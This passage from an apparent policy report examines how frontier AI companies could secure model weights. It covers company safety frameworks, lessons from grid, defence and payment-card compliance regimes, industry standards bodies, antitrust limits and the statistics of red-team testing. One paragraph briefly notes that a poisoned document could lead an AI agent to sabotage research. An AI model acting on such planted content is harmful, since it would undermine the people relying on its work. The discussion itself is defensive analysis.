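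| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Fully automated AI research | SL4 | Recommendation that depends on the whole field |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | High or Critical capability | OpenAI's own controls, with no RAND level | Requirement that OpenAI may loosen if a rival releases a comparable model without safeguards |
| Meta, February 2025 | Unique help with a catastrophic attack | Restricted access and protection against theft | Limited by what is commercially practicable |
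| xAI, August 2025 | None for higher security | Protection against non-state thieves | Statement about existing security |

The 2025 entries may not reflect later revisions, and OpenAI's rewrite in particular could change its row. As written, none of these frameworks contains an unconditional promise to reach SL4 by a stated date or at a stated capability. OpenAI's requirement for Critical models sounds the firmest, but OpenAI decides which controls are sufficient, so an outsider cannot tell which class of attacker those controls would need to stop.

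### Whether one company can carry the cost

Anthropic's main defence of version 3 is that one developer cannot make the world safe by stopping alone. It argues that if it paused while others continued, the least careful companies would set the pace and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. Williams and Freund accept that this problem is real. They think that once Anthropic doubted it could meet its old promises, it could pause and fall behind, use the escape clause and play down the added risk, or drop the promise openly. They prefer the last option.

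The defence is stronger for some protections than for others. Anthropic cited RAND's judgement that SL5 was impossible at the time to show how hard the higher levels are. But the promise it gave up was closer to SL4, which RAND described as a serious burden on productivity and convenience. Much of that burden begins only with full adoption, so Anthropic could promise to start the slowest preparations for SL4 on its own, while making full adoption conditional on what others do.

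Supporters also argue that burdensome promises discourage honesty. Under the old policy, Anthropic would have faced expensive security requirements or even a pause if it declared that a model had crossed a high threshold, which gave it a reason not to make that declaration. Its behaviour since then is consistent with this argument. In November it announced, based on a forecast, that it had met the threshold, before any released model had clearly done so. It might have been slower to announce this if doing so had forced it to stop training. The example also supports the critics, since the company could be candid partly because the announcement had so few consequences.

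Anthropic chooses its goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact. Critics object to this control, and Williams and Freund compare it to a student grading their own homework. The board approves changes to the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that elects some of the company's directors. But Anthropic may publish a new version on the day it takes effect, so it doesn't have to warn anyone outside the company. An annual outside review checks whether the company followed its procedures, but not whether its security is good enough.

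Past revisions partly support this complaint. Anthropic narrowed ASL-3 days before activating it, and revised the research threshold three times between February and July 2026. In the policy's first year it finished a round of tests three days late, then lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six. It explained each change publicly, and some of its reasons are good, such as the risk that rushed tests miss dangerous abilities. Still, if the company can revise a promise whenever it becomes hard to keep, that promise offers little assurance about the most difficult step.

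A rule that nobody can revise would also fail, because attackers and models change. Anthropic could keep its freedom to update the policy but give, say, 90 days' notice before weakening a security commitment. Williams and Freund suggest minimum staffing or investment for the roadmap's goals, and board approval before the release of models above a certain capability. Minimum staffing would be easy to check, and could start from the 5 to 10 percent of employees that Anthropic once expected ASL-3 to need.

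Dario Amodei relies more on reputation. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he describes a "Race to the Top" in which good practices spread because they attract staff and customers. He asks recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic, and says that rivals almost always take more interest after a few recruits do so. The spread of safety frameworks since 2023 fits that account. Security is harder to spread this way, because recruits and customers can read a policy but cannot see whether a network is properly isolated. Reputation can also lower standards. Williams and Freund worry that other companies will cite version 3 as a reason to weaken their own promises without copying its risk reports or roadmap.

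Outside checks would make reputation a stronger incentive for companies to keep their security promises. Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, independent reviewers who have access similar to an employee's. If their work extended to security, they could report which hardening measures were unfinished in July 2027 and how serious the gaps were, without publishing details that would help an attacker.

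## What other industries' security rules show

A company that writes its own security standard can also weaken it. Grid operators, defence contractors and businesses that accept payment cards can no longer do this, because a government or an industry body sets their rules. Mitch and colleagues studied several of these compliance regimes to learn what a similar regime for AI would need.

### How RAND chose its cases

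A RAND study refers to seven US regimes, though it lists eight. Five cover chemical plants, the electricity grid, nuclear reactors, health records and payment cards. The other three apply to companies that handle classified information, handle sensitive defence information or sell cloud services to the government. RAND picked regimes that differed in who ran them, what they protected and whether taking part was voluntary.

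The researchers also held 17 interviews with people from government, the AI industry and cybersecurity, mostly about which controls AI companies find hardest and where the government could help. Some officials were reluctant to talk because a new administration was taking office, and few current employees of AI companies took part.

A bigger weakness is the shortage of public data on how secure the regulated organisations are. RAND could not say which regime produces the best security. Its cases are fairly good evidence of what makes organisations follow a rule, but much weaker evidence of whether following it keeps attackers out.

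### Four elements and two principles

RAND found four elements in every regime and concluded that a regime works less well when any of them is weak. The first is institutional capacity, which means legal authority, staff and expertise. Electricity companies set up voluntary standards after a blackout in 1965 cut off more than 30 million people, but some companies did not fully follow them. Congress made enforcement possible only in 2005, after an even larger blackout. Enforcement also requires enough staff, and the office that enforces the US health privacy law was at one point down to 60 investigators for more than a million organisations.

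A regime also needs clear security requirements. Some regimes prescribe specific controls, which are easy to check but can encourage box-ticking. Others set an outcome and let each organisation decide how to reach it. Sites that stored dangerous chemicals had to meet 18 such outcomes, so a university could secure one building instead of fencing off its campus. RAND's security levels combine the two approaches. Even flexible rules can become outdated. The Department of Homeland Security did not revise its cybersecurity guidance for chemical sites for more than a decade, and some found it no longer applied to them.

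The evidence is strongest on verification. The Pentagon at first let contractors vouch for their own security. When auditors examined a sample in 2019, they found contractors without multifactor login, which RAND's scale for AI companies expects even at SL1. Health regulators also found widespread failures once they began proactive audits. But outside checks can also miss problems. Independent tests of the payment card industry's scanning tools showed that some missed known flaws, so businesses with serious weaknesses received certificates.

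Penalties for breaking security rules can include fines, bad publicity or the loss of a licence or contract. Most regimes use these sparingly and give an organisation time to fix its faults first. The threat of losing a licence or contract works only on organisations that need one. A nuclear plant cannot run without a licence, but a company that finds the rules for classified work too burdensome can give up that work.

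RAND adds two principles that make organisations more willing to comply. Proportionality means matching the demands to an organisation's risk and resources. Consultation means involving the affected companies when drafting the rules, and explaining what the rules require. Consultation is riskier in an industry with only a few companies, because each can more easily steer the standard towards what it already does.

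### Three phase-ins compared

The three regimes below introduced stronger requirements in stages. The Pentagon phased in outside checks, the payment card industry phased in individual requirements, and the electricity industry started with its most important systems.

| | Defence contractors (CMMC) | Payment cards (PCI DSS 4.0) | Electricity grid (CIP version 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Rulemaking from 2019 | Published March 2022 | Approved November 2013 |
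| First obligations | Self-assessment, November 2025 | 13 new requirements, compulsory for all by March 2024 | High- and medium-impact systems, planned for April 2016 |
| Full force | Planned for November 2028, now suspended | March 2025 | Low-impact systems, planned for April 2017 |
| Total time | Nine years as planned | Three years | About three years and four months as planned |

### The Pentagon's certification programme

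The Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) was supposed to replace contractors' own assurances with independent checks. *CMMC in Effect Cybersecurity Compliance Measures* (2026), a guide from the law firm Morgan Lewis, describes its phases. From 10 November 2025, contractors assessed themselves. In November 2026, private assessors were to start checking contractors at Level 2, which has 110 requirements. Government assessors would start checking those at Level 3, which adds 24 more, in November 2027, and the programme would be fully in force in November 2028.

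The 110 requirements stayed the same between the first two steps, so a contractor had a year to meet them before an outside assessment. A company could also pass conditionally with a score of 80 percent if it closed the remaining gaps within 180 days, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Recapping CMMC Level 2 Considerations for Government Contractors* (2025). Purdue MEP's *Understanding the CMMC Phase-In Plan* explains that contracts for commercial off-the-shelf products were exempt.

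On 13 July 2026, four months before the outside checks were due to begin, the Pentagon suspended them and every later step. The Department of War's *Forging the Arsenal of Freedom* (2026), which announced the decision, kept the self-assessments and promised some assessments led by the government. It cited "prohibitive compliance costs" and said the programme was driving innovative companies out of defence work.

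The cost estimates come from the Small Business Administration, which had pressed for relief. Troutman Pepper Locke's *Years in the Making, Suspended in a Day* (2026) puts them at about $593,800 for a small firm that needs an outside assessment and $388,600 for one that can assess itself. If the two figures describe similar firms, suspending the outside assessment would save a firm about a third of the cost. It would also remove the part of the programme that addressed what auditors had found in 2019.

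The Pentagon also had too few assessors. *Pentagon Needs More CMMC Third-Party Assessors to Increase Compliance Rates* (Host, 2026) cites experts who thought the programme needed thousands, when it had around 100. According to GovConWire, the head of the Small Business Administration put the number of affected small businesses at more than 100,000. If only a third of them needed an outside assessment, 100 assessors would each have had more than 330 to do.

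This problem was foreseeable. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, found that the Pentagon had not planned for a shortage of private assessors. Officials replied that they could issue waivers, but GAO objected that waivers would not fix the shortage and that issuing many could undermine the programme.

Contractors mostly welcomed the pause. The Pentagon received more than 1,100 responses to its request for comments, and over half supported the pause, according to SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026). Most respondents would have had to pay for the checks, so their support is weak evidence of whether the checks were worth having. The Cyber AB, the programme's accreditation body, has the opposite interest. It defended the use of private assessors as the "converse of bureaucracy", but accepted that the programme could cut duplicate paperwork. By 27 October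 the Pentagon's task force had outlined short- and medium-term reforms, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026).

Seven years after rulemaking began, contractors are again mainly attesting to their own compliance. The mandatory outside checks never started, so there is no record of how they affect security.

### The payment card standard

The payment card industry kept to its dates. Its standards council published version 4.0 of the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS) in March 2022, with 64 new requirements. According to *PCI DSS v4.0 Part 3*, a presentation by the council's head of standards (Sutcliffe, 2023), 13 requirements applied as soon as a company was assessed under the new version. The old version expired on 31 March 2024, and the other 51 requirements became compulsory a year later. Sutcliffe said these dates would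 not change. Eleven of the 64 requirements applied only to service providers, so an ordinary shop had fewer to meet.

Some of the guidance came late. According to the PCI Security Standards Council's *Coffee with the Council Podcast*, businesses told the council that they needed more help with some of the rules for online shops, and it responded with new guidance and a revised self-assessment form. Blackfoot's *PCI DSS v4 Future-Dated April 2025 Requirements* dates that form to 30 January 2025, which left merchants 60 days to adjust. Even a fixed deadline can surprise people if the regulator explains its requirements late.

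Some companies also looked for ways around the deadline. In TrustedSec's *Playing Games with PCI Compliance Deadlines*, an assessor promised "absolutely no mercy" for clients who backdated documents, and noted that they'd had two years' notice of the first requirements and three years' of the rest.

The card industry had a large advantage over the Pentagon because version 4.0 updated an existing regime, with the council, assessors and forms already in place. Its three-year timetable is a fair guide to how long it takes to raise an existing standard, but a new regime for AI would also need to create an organisation to run it. The timetable also does not show whether less card data was stolen afterwards.

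### The electricity grid

In electricity, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), an industry body, drafts the security standards, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves them and makes them binding. FERC's *Version 5 Critical Infrastructure Protection Reliability Standards* (2013) approved standards that sort systems by how much harm their loss could do to the grid. The rule took effect in February 2014. Under the plan FERC (2020) describes, high- and medium-impact systems had 24 months to comply and low-impact systems had 36, with both periods rounded up to the start of the next quarter.

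It makes sense to secure the most important systems first, but the systems left until later can together pose a large risk. The chair of FERC said in 2023 that the "vast majority" of grid assets counted as low-impact, according to Morgan Lewis' *FERC Approves Vendor-Focused Cybersecurity Protections for Low-Impact Systems* (2023). Regulators had grown worried that an attacker could disable many of these assets at once, so they approved new rules on suppliers' remote access to them. The rules took effect only in April 2026 because companies needed time to buy and install equipment. In March 2026, FERC (2026) approved still stronger protection for low-impact systems.

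An AI company could make the same mistake by hardening only the servers that hold its weights. The unauthorised group that reached Mythos Preview in April used a contractor's access.

S&P Global (2020) reported that during the pandemic FERC delayed three cybersecurity standards, including one on supply chains, by three months so that the industry could concentrate on keeping the power on. FERC also delayed several other reliability standards by six months. These short delays did far less damage than the Pentagon's open-ended suspension because companies still knew when they had to be ready.

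The grid rules have lagged further behind technology. Virtualisation lets one physical machine run several virtual computers, and businesses had used it for many years before NERC asked FERC in July 2024 to approve standards that fully accommodate it. FERC agreed in March 2026, and the changes take effect in April 2028, according to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Approves Virtualization CIP Reliability Standards and Definitions* (2026). Rules on watching for intruders inside a network have even later deadlines. Inside Privacy's *FERC Finalizes New Internal Network Security Monitoring Requirements for Bulk Electric Systems* lists October 2028 for certain control centres and October 2030 for everyone else.

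### RAND's four models for AI

Mitch and colleagues used their cases to sketch four ways of raising security at AI companies. The four differ mainly in what happens to a company that refuses.

Under a government mandate, Congress would pass a law, and a strengthened version of the Commerce Department's AI standards centre would enforce it. Companies would fall into three tiers by the computing power used to train their models, with the strictest rules above 10²⁶ operations. The baseline controls could resemble SL3, and the outcomes required of the top tier would approach SL4. Government hackers would test the defences. A company that failed an audit would get, for example, 30 days to fix a critical fault and 90 days for a moderate one.

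RAND suggests that fines for the worst violations start at $10 million and grow by $5 million a day. Anthropic takes in about $183 million a day at its third-quarter rate, so the daily increase would be less than 3 percent of its daily revenue. RAND would also cap total fines, perhaps at 2 percent of annual revenue, which is about $1.3 billion for Anthropic at the same rate. In the earlier worked example, the extra security that society wanted would leave shareholders $667 million worse off. A $1.3 billion fine would outweigh that loss if it were certain to be imposed, but only barely if the chance were 50 percent. This comparison leaves out lost research time. The regulator's power to halt training or deployment would probably matter more than fines to a company in a race.

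**Authorisation for federal use.** An AI company would need security approval before federal agencies could use its models. The government would extend its existing programme for approving cloud services and add a clause to its contracts. RAND points out that agencies can already use some frontier models through approved cloud services, even though the developer has not applied the full set of controls to the systems where it builds the models. Requiring approval for the company would close this gap.

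Under industry certification, a consortium of AI companies would agree on a standard, have outside auditors check its members and publish a list of those that passed. It could suspend a member or take away its certificate.

**Self-regulation with government help.** Companies would choose their own controls. The government would help develop standards, share intelligence about attackers, and give companies access to its hackers and staff vetting programmes.

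RAND rates the four models on the security they would achieve, how likely companies are to comply, and how well they limit the burden on industry. The last column below reverses the third rating, so "heavy" means RAND gave the model a low score for limiting the burden.

| Model | Security | Likelihood of compliance | Burden on companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government mandate | High | High | Heavy |
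| Authorisation for federal use | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Industry certification | Medium-low | Medium-low | Light |
| Self-regulation with government help | Low | Low | Light |

These ratings are based on judgement, not measurement. RAND lacked the data to rank even the existing regimes by how secure they make their members. The order is plausible, since a rule that binds everyone and carries penalties should achieve more than one that companies can ignore. But each model is rated as if it were already running as designed, and the phase-ins show how much can go wrong before then.

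The Pentagon gave up its outside checks for the time being, despite having valuable contracts to offer and years of rulemaking behind it. The statutory authority for the chemical regime expired in 2023, so the government can no longer enforce it. Suppose a mandate would cut the yearly risk of theft by 15 percentage points but had a one-in-three chance of surviving intact. Its expected benefit would be 5 points, the same as a weaker scheme that was certain to deliver 5.

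The low rating for industry certification is also open to some doubt. RAND argues that even industry-led regimes, such as those for electricity and payment cards, depend on powers the government has authorised. That is true of electricity, but it is hard to reconcile with RAND's own description of the payment card consortium, which enforces its standard itself. Card companies and banks can write the standard into their contracts with merchants, and a shop that cannot take cards loses sales at once. An AI consortium would need similar leverage over its members, and at present it would have little more than reputation.

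### How far the comparison holds

Frontier AI has perhaps a dozen companies, so the shortage of inspectors that badly weakened other regimes should be easier to solve. American health care as a whole once had 60 investigators, and the same number split among 12 AI companies would give each a team of five. Each team could learn one company's systems thoroughly instead of working through a standard checklist. Finding people with the right skills would still be hard, because far fewer people can imitate a state's hackers than can audit a password policy.

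A small industry also makes companies harder to punish. The Pentagon can replace a machine shop that fails an audit much more easily than it can replace one of the few companies with a frontier model. Suspending such a company might also give its lead to a rival with worse security, and the company would certainly use that argument against a suspension. Smaller penalties that a regulator is willing to use may therefore be more effective than the threat of a shutdown that nobody expects it to carry out.

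RAND's warning that compliance can drive out small businesses has less force for a security rule that covers only the largest AI developers. At its recent revenue, Anthropic earns the estimated cost of a small firm's CMMC certification in under five minutes. The warning would matter again if the rule's thresholds were low enough to include start-ups.

However, the Pentagon objected to CMMC not only because of its cost but also because it slowed the delivery of new technology. AI companies could make the second objection more strongly, because their leads may last only months. A regime that assumed rich companies would comply easily could therefore meet the same resistance as one that bankrupted small companies.

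The most serious difference is how fast AI advances. The grid's virtualisation rules will take 45 months from NERC's request to their effective date. At the four-month doubling time used earlier, AI capabilities would double 11 times in that period. RAND's proposed tiers would also become outdated. At the historical rate of improvement in algorithms, a model that needs 10²⁶ operations to train today would need a tenth as many in about 27 months, so an equally dangerous model could then fall into the middle tier. Officials could lower the threshold, but they would have to do so repeatedly.

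RAND's lists of controls go out of date faster than its classes of attacker, so a law could set the class of attacker that companies must withstand and the deadline, and leave the list of controls to a technical body that revises it every few months. Other industries' slow timetables are a reasonable guide for construction, even where they are a poor guide for software. Electricity companies received 24 to 36 months to install equipment, which is close to the 30 months assumed earlier for a secure AI facility.

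The comparison with other industries is weakest for attacks by states. Auditors found mostly basic failures at contractors and hospitals, and fixing them would stop ordinary criminals. RAND rates its government mandate highly partly because it would defend against states, but its cases provide no evidence that a compliance regime has kept out a top-priority state operation. A regulator could find out whether its rules would do so only by having skilled teams attack the companies. It would need to recruit and train those teams before the first deadline, which the Pentagon did not manage to do with its assessors.

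## Shared industry standards and how to check them

Frontier AI companies could adopt a common security standard without waiting for a law. Unlike payment card companies, they cannot cut off a business that refuses to comply. Each would join only if it expected its rivals to comply too, so they would need a way to check.

### What the companies would sign

The companies would need a common standard, and in 2023 no suitable one existed. Ee, O'Brien and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* that AI had no equivalent of NIST's catalogue of about 1,000 cybersecurity controls. By July 2026 there were several candidates, and NIST (2026) put four on a workshop agenda: the SL5 draft, an SL3 standard from RAND, a framework from the Commerce Department's AI standards centre, and AI705, which adapts the intelligence agencies' rules for secure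 rooms to AI data centres. None of the workshop's talks was specifically about SL4, although SL4 is the next step for companies at roughly SL3.

The agreement should set separate dates for preparation and for full operation. Members might promise to pass an outside SL3 test and start building a secure site in 2027, but decide later when to move research into it. The dates could take effect only once four of the five leading companies had signed, so that none had to go first. The fifth could still refuse to sign and avoid the slowdown, which would make it an obvious target for thieves.

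Outside assessors should work for the body that runs the standard and be paid from a common fund, so that they do not lose a customer when they fail a company. The SL5 draft is weaker on this point because it lets a company's own chief security officer or site security manager approve its secure rooms.

A public register would list each company's verified level, the systems it covers, the date of the last assessment and any missed deadlines. The list of systems matters because a company could earn a certificate for the data centre that serves customers while its research network remained much less secure. Members could also pay a deposit that they would lose if they missed a deadline without a good reason.

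### The SL5 Task Force

The SL5 Task Force is the most advanced attempt to write such a text for the top security level. It began in March 2025 and developed within the Institute for Security and Technology, a US nonprofit. Its technical track alone now has about 100 participants. Thiergart has since become chief executive of Security Level 5, which she founded to continue the work, according to *Lisa Thiergart, Luis Cosio, Guy (SL5 Task Force)*, a page from the research training programme MATS.

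SL5 Task Force's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* describes two tracks. In the executive track, decision-makers from AI companies, data centre operators, chip suppliers and government identify obstacles and steer the work. In the technical track, company engineers and government security specialists draft controls and look for flaws in them. Its working groups cover machines, networks, software, supply chains and personnel. Including both engineers and government specialists is useful because the engineers know which controls would halt research and the specialists know more about how states break in.

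The acknowledgments list in the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* includes OpenAI's chief information security officer, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer and a former cybersecurity director of the NSA. Nobody on the list was identified as a current employee of Google, Meta or xAI, but the list was unfinished and included only people who wanted to be acknowledged.

The draft states that being on the list does not imply endorsement of everything in the draft. Companies have contributed staff time and advice, but the task force's description of its work mentions no company promising to adopt the standard, meet a deadline or accept outside assessment.

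For the next stage, MATS describes plans to build a prototype SL5 data centre with frontier companies during 2026, test its components physically and measure how productive researchers are behind an air gap. A published result could supply the figure that Anthropic left out of its October update. The task force thinks SL5 will probably arrive after AI can automate AI research on the current path.

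### The Frontier Model Forum

The Frontier Model Forum has a broader remit and more formal corporate backing. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. SpaceXAI, which makes the Grok models, is not a member. The Forum publishes guidance, funds research and runs a confidential channel for members to share information about threats, weaknesses and worrying model capabilities.

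The Frontier Model Forum's *Publications* page lists a brief on basic security practices from July 2024 and a report on third-party assessments from August 2025. In 2026 the Forum added work on distillation in February, incident reporting in May and the security of AI agents in June. Its two July briefs cover biological tools and testing models in several languages.

Chris Meserole, the Forum's executive director, summarised the work on agents for Congress in *The AI Security Landscape* (2026). It divides an agent into the model, the software around it, the environment where it runs and the tools it can use. The model and its software can fail unpredictably, so companies should place firm limits on the environment and tools. An agent is especially dangerous if it can read private data, receive untrusted content and communicate with the outside world. Meserole suggests that no single agent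 doing risky work should have all three abilities. An air gap would prevent communication with the outside world, but a poisoned document could still cause an agent inside to sabotage research.

Meserole also told Congress that new AI capabilities do not demand new security practices, but the SL5 draft calls some of its requirements significant departures from current practice. The two positions are mostly compatible. Familiar controls would take a company through most of SL3, while stopping a top-priority state operation requires chips and isolated networks that ordinary companies do not use. The Forum's guidance is therefore a better starting point for an agreement's early deadlines than for its later ones.

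### What competition law allows

The Forum's members limit what they discuss partly because of US competition law. In April 2026, Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* reported that three members were sharing information to detect distillation. According to Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, Meserole later testified that members had been cautious even about discussing how to identify distillation and had not discussed how to counter it.

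Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the rule of reason, which weighs the benefits to competition against the harm. They treat a few kinds as illegal per se, whatever the justification. An agreement to limit output is a classic example, and Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, warns that a joint pause in AI development could count as one.

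A security standard should be easier to defend than a pause because the companies would be agreeing on how well to protect their models rather than how many to make. The risk grows as the agreement gets closer to controlling what each company may develop or sell. The table applies Felstead's reasoning to security.

| Arrangement | Likely legal risk |
|---|---|
| Each company decides alone to follow a public standard | Low, because there is no agreement |
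| Companies write a voluntary standard together | Moderate; probably the rule of reason |
| Each company signs a separate contract with the same assessor | Moderate; higher if one company's failure restricts the others |
| Companies agree not to train or release models until all reach SL4 | High; possibly illegal per se |

Public safety is a weak defence in an antitrust case. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger the public. The Supreme Court called this "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". AI companies would do better to argue that a standard gives customers a more secure product and lets them compare suppliers. Their case would be stronger if the standard specified which attacker companies must stop, let each company find the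 fastest way to comply, and was open to every developer. Companies should also avoid discussing release dates and product plans in their meetings about the standard.

Felstead points out that the firm commitments, verification and penalties that make an agreement effective also make it easier for a plaintiff to prove that the agreement exists. On 18 September 2026, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI over an alleged agreement to slow down. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) explains that the complaint relies on executives' public statements and press reports, not internal documents. The complaint cites Amodei's remark that some safety talks would need an antitrust waiver as a sign that the companies knew the risk. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the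 plaintiffs want triple damages and an injunction, but accept that a company may slow down on its own. A public register with joint deadlines would give a similar plaintiff much clearer evidence of an agreement, though the agreement would also be easier to defend.

There is little official guidance on cooperation between competitors. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) withdrew their general guidelines in late 2024 and began consulting on new ones in February 2026, ProMarket reports. Companies can ask the Justice Department for a business review letter on a specific plan. Just Security objects that this often takes months, which is too slow for an urgent threat, but the delay is acceptable for a standard with deadlines years away. Neither a letter nor guidelines would stop private plaintiffs or state governments from suing.

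Only legislation would give companies firmer protection. In 2014 the two agencies announced that competition law should not prevent companies from sharing information about cyberattacks, and 20 months later Congress enacted similar protection. A bipartisan bill introduced by two senators and two representatives in July 2026 would protect companies that share information about AI security risks, including theft by China, Russia, North Korea or Iran. It would also protect companies that coordinate delays, if they notify the Justice Department first. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports a parallel effort to pass a narrow exemption as part of the annual defence bill.

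The July bill would require companies to prove that they had acted in good faith and exclusively to address the listed risks. Exclusive purpose could be difficult to prove for a security standard, because protecting model weights from China also protects a company's profits from competitors. Congress could avoid this problem by requiring only that addressing the listed risks be the primary purpose.

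An antitrust exemption has powerful opponents. The FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, questioned the companies' sincerity in seeking both regulation and an exemption, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse. Most of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also opposed an exemption, but many wanted guidance. One suggested a standard-setting organisation to work within existing law, while another warned that industries had often used safety to disguise anticompetitive standards. These doubts are strongest for an agreement about pace. Companies could begin with a voluntary standard and separate contracts with an assessor, and ask for a review letter while that work is under way.

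### Four ways to check a claimed level

Suppose a company claims that only 30 people can copy its model weights. A control checklist would show that the company has a rule limiting access. An auditor who compares the rule with the access records might find that 80 people have permission. A team simulating an attack might find a forgotten backup that any of 500 employees could copy. An outside evaluator who stays all year might notice that the company gave another 100 people access a week after the audit.

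| Method | What it checks well | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Control checklist | Whether required measures exist | Measures that do not work, and attacks the list does not cover |
| Document audit | Whether records match the company's rules | Unrecorded activity and forgotten systems |
| Simulated attack | Whether the defences work together | Routes the team did not try or could not lawfully use |
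| Permanent outside evaluator | Changes between audits | Anything the company does not show, and problems the evaluator grows used to |

Checklists and audits are cheap enough to cover every control, and they suit SL1 to SL3, where most remaining weaknesses are ordinary. They are much less convincing at SL4 and SL5, because a state can exploit a flaw that isn't in any record.

Simulated attacks test more directly whether a company's security would stop a real attacker, but they leave out some of the most worrying methods. Hired testers cannot place an agent in a company for five years or threaten an employee's family, as a state can. Document audits of vetting and staff monitoring have to cover part of that gap.

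Permanent evaluators add risk, because each is another person a spy could recruit. Under the earlier one-in-a-thousand assumption about insiders, adding ten evaluators to the 30 people who can copy the weights would raise the annual risk of theft from about 3 percent to 4 percent. Evaluators who check security can usually avoid adding this risk, because they need access to records, settings and staff more than to the weights. The *Secure Access to Frontier AI Taskforce* at RUSI, a British defence institute, is studying how to manage the risks of giving outsiders access to frontier models.

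### What eight failed attacks can prove

If eight teams, each as strong as the attacker a security level is meant to stop, independently attack a company and all fail, the result rules out, at 95 percent confidence, only success chances above about 31 percent per attack. If each attack has a chance p of succeeding, the chance that all eight fail is (1 − p)⁸, which equals 5 percent when p is about 31 percent. The real chance of success may be far lower, but eight tests are too few to show it.

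| Independent attacks, all unsuccessful | Highest success chance still plausible at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 8 | 31% |
| 29 | 10% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

RAND's definition of SL4 requires only that a system probably stop most standard state operations. Read literally, eight failed attacks of that strength are good evidence for the claim, because they put an upper bound of 31 percent on the success rate, well below half. But a state can try again. Even at a 5 percent chance per attempt, ten independent attempts would have about a 40 percent chance of at least one success.

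The calculation also assumes the attacks are independent, but eight attempts by one firm with the same tools may provide little more evidence than one. The result applies only to attackers of the same strength, so eight failures by ten-person teams do not show that a company could stop 100 state specialists. It also goes out of date as the company changes its network and attackers get better models.

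Testing each layer separately can provide more evidence for the same effort. Suppose the weights sit behind four layers, and assessors attack each one eight times, starting each time from the position of an intruder who has already beaten the layers outside it. If all 32 attacks fail, the chance of beating any one layer could still be as high as 42 percent. This ceiling is higher than it would be for a single layer tested eight times, because it has to hold for all four layers at once. But an intruder has to beat all four, which puts the ceiling on their overall chance of success at about 3 percent (0.42⁴). Reaching the same ceiling by testing attacks through all four layers would take 95 failed attempts. The calculation works only if the layers are independent. If one administrator can switch off all four, the 3 percent figure no longer holds, so assessors should look for such shared weaknesses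 first.

### Publishing results without helping attackers

A company's full test report would show attackers where to try breaking in, but without any published results, outsiders have to take the company's security on trust. The Frontier Model Forum has faced a similar problem and, according to its *AI-Cyber Workstream*, has experts review its publications on cyber threats before release. Ee and colleagues likewise suggest restricting access to databases of attack methods.

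Much of the information about security is safe to publish. Anyone can read the SL5 draft, so a state gains little from knowing that a company uses two encryption devices on each link. It would gain far more from knowing the location of an unpatched server. The public register could therefore leave out technical findings, which assessors would give in full only to the company's board, the standards body and perhaps a government agency.

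Even a rating published without details can help an attacker choose a target. If the register moved a company from SL4 to SL3, spy services would see the change. The standards body could give the company 90 days to repair a serious fault before changing the entry, but customers and rivals would be relying on a false rating during that time. A fair compromise would be to mark the entry "under review" immediately without giving the reason. The body would then also have to review companies at random under the same label, because otherwise the label would reveal that something was wrong.

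### The shortage of assessors

Full-scale simulated attacks would need more specialists than the industry could plausibly spare. RAND's standard state operation involves 100 specialists for a year, so simulating eight against one company would take 800 specialist-years. At the $300,000 a job assumed earlier, wages would come to $240 million. Companies could afford that, but testing a dozen of them would take 9,600 specialists for a year. Layer tests reduce the work considerably, and AI models can do some of it. But nobody has settled how to run a test at the highest level, and MATS lists SL5 red-teaming methods among the things the task force has yet to develop.

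AI companies are hiring the people best qualified to assess them. Many other experts helped to write the standard or advise the companies that will have to meet it. There are so few experts that banning everyone who has ever worked for a frontier company would leave almost no assessors. The standards body could instead bar assessors from reviewing a recent employer, and send assessors from at least two organisations to each company.

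A single shared assessment team would use scarce experts more efficiently than a separate team for each company. It could also recognise attack methods it had seen elsewhere. But its files would describe the weaknesses of every frontier developer, making the team as attractive a target for spy services as any company it assessed. The team would need security at least as strong as the level it certified, and someone else would have to check this.

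## Government as buyer and funder

A government can refuse to buy from a company that breaks an industry body's rules, while the body itself can do little more than suspend the company. A government can also pay for buildings and research that no company would fund alone. The United States has passed a law making security a condition of defence contracts for AI, but it has done much less to pay for that security.

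### How section 1513 works

A purchasing condition binds a company only through a contract the company signs. U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) uses this method for AI. The National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) is the annual US defence act, and the FY2026 version became law on 18 December 2025.

The law requires the Pentagon to write a framework of cybersecurity and physical security standards for the AI it buys. The Pentagon must then amend its contracting rules, or "take other similar action", so that contractors have to follow the framework.

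A contractor that broke the rules could lose its contract. It could also face a case under the False Claims Act, which penalizes companies that obtain government money by deception. In *AI Supply Chain and Security*, the law firm Freshfields expects the new AI requirements to attract such cases. It cites a steady series of settlements in 2025 with contractors that had accepted cybersecurity terms without investing enough to meet them.

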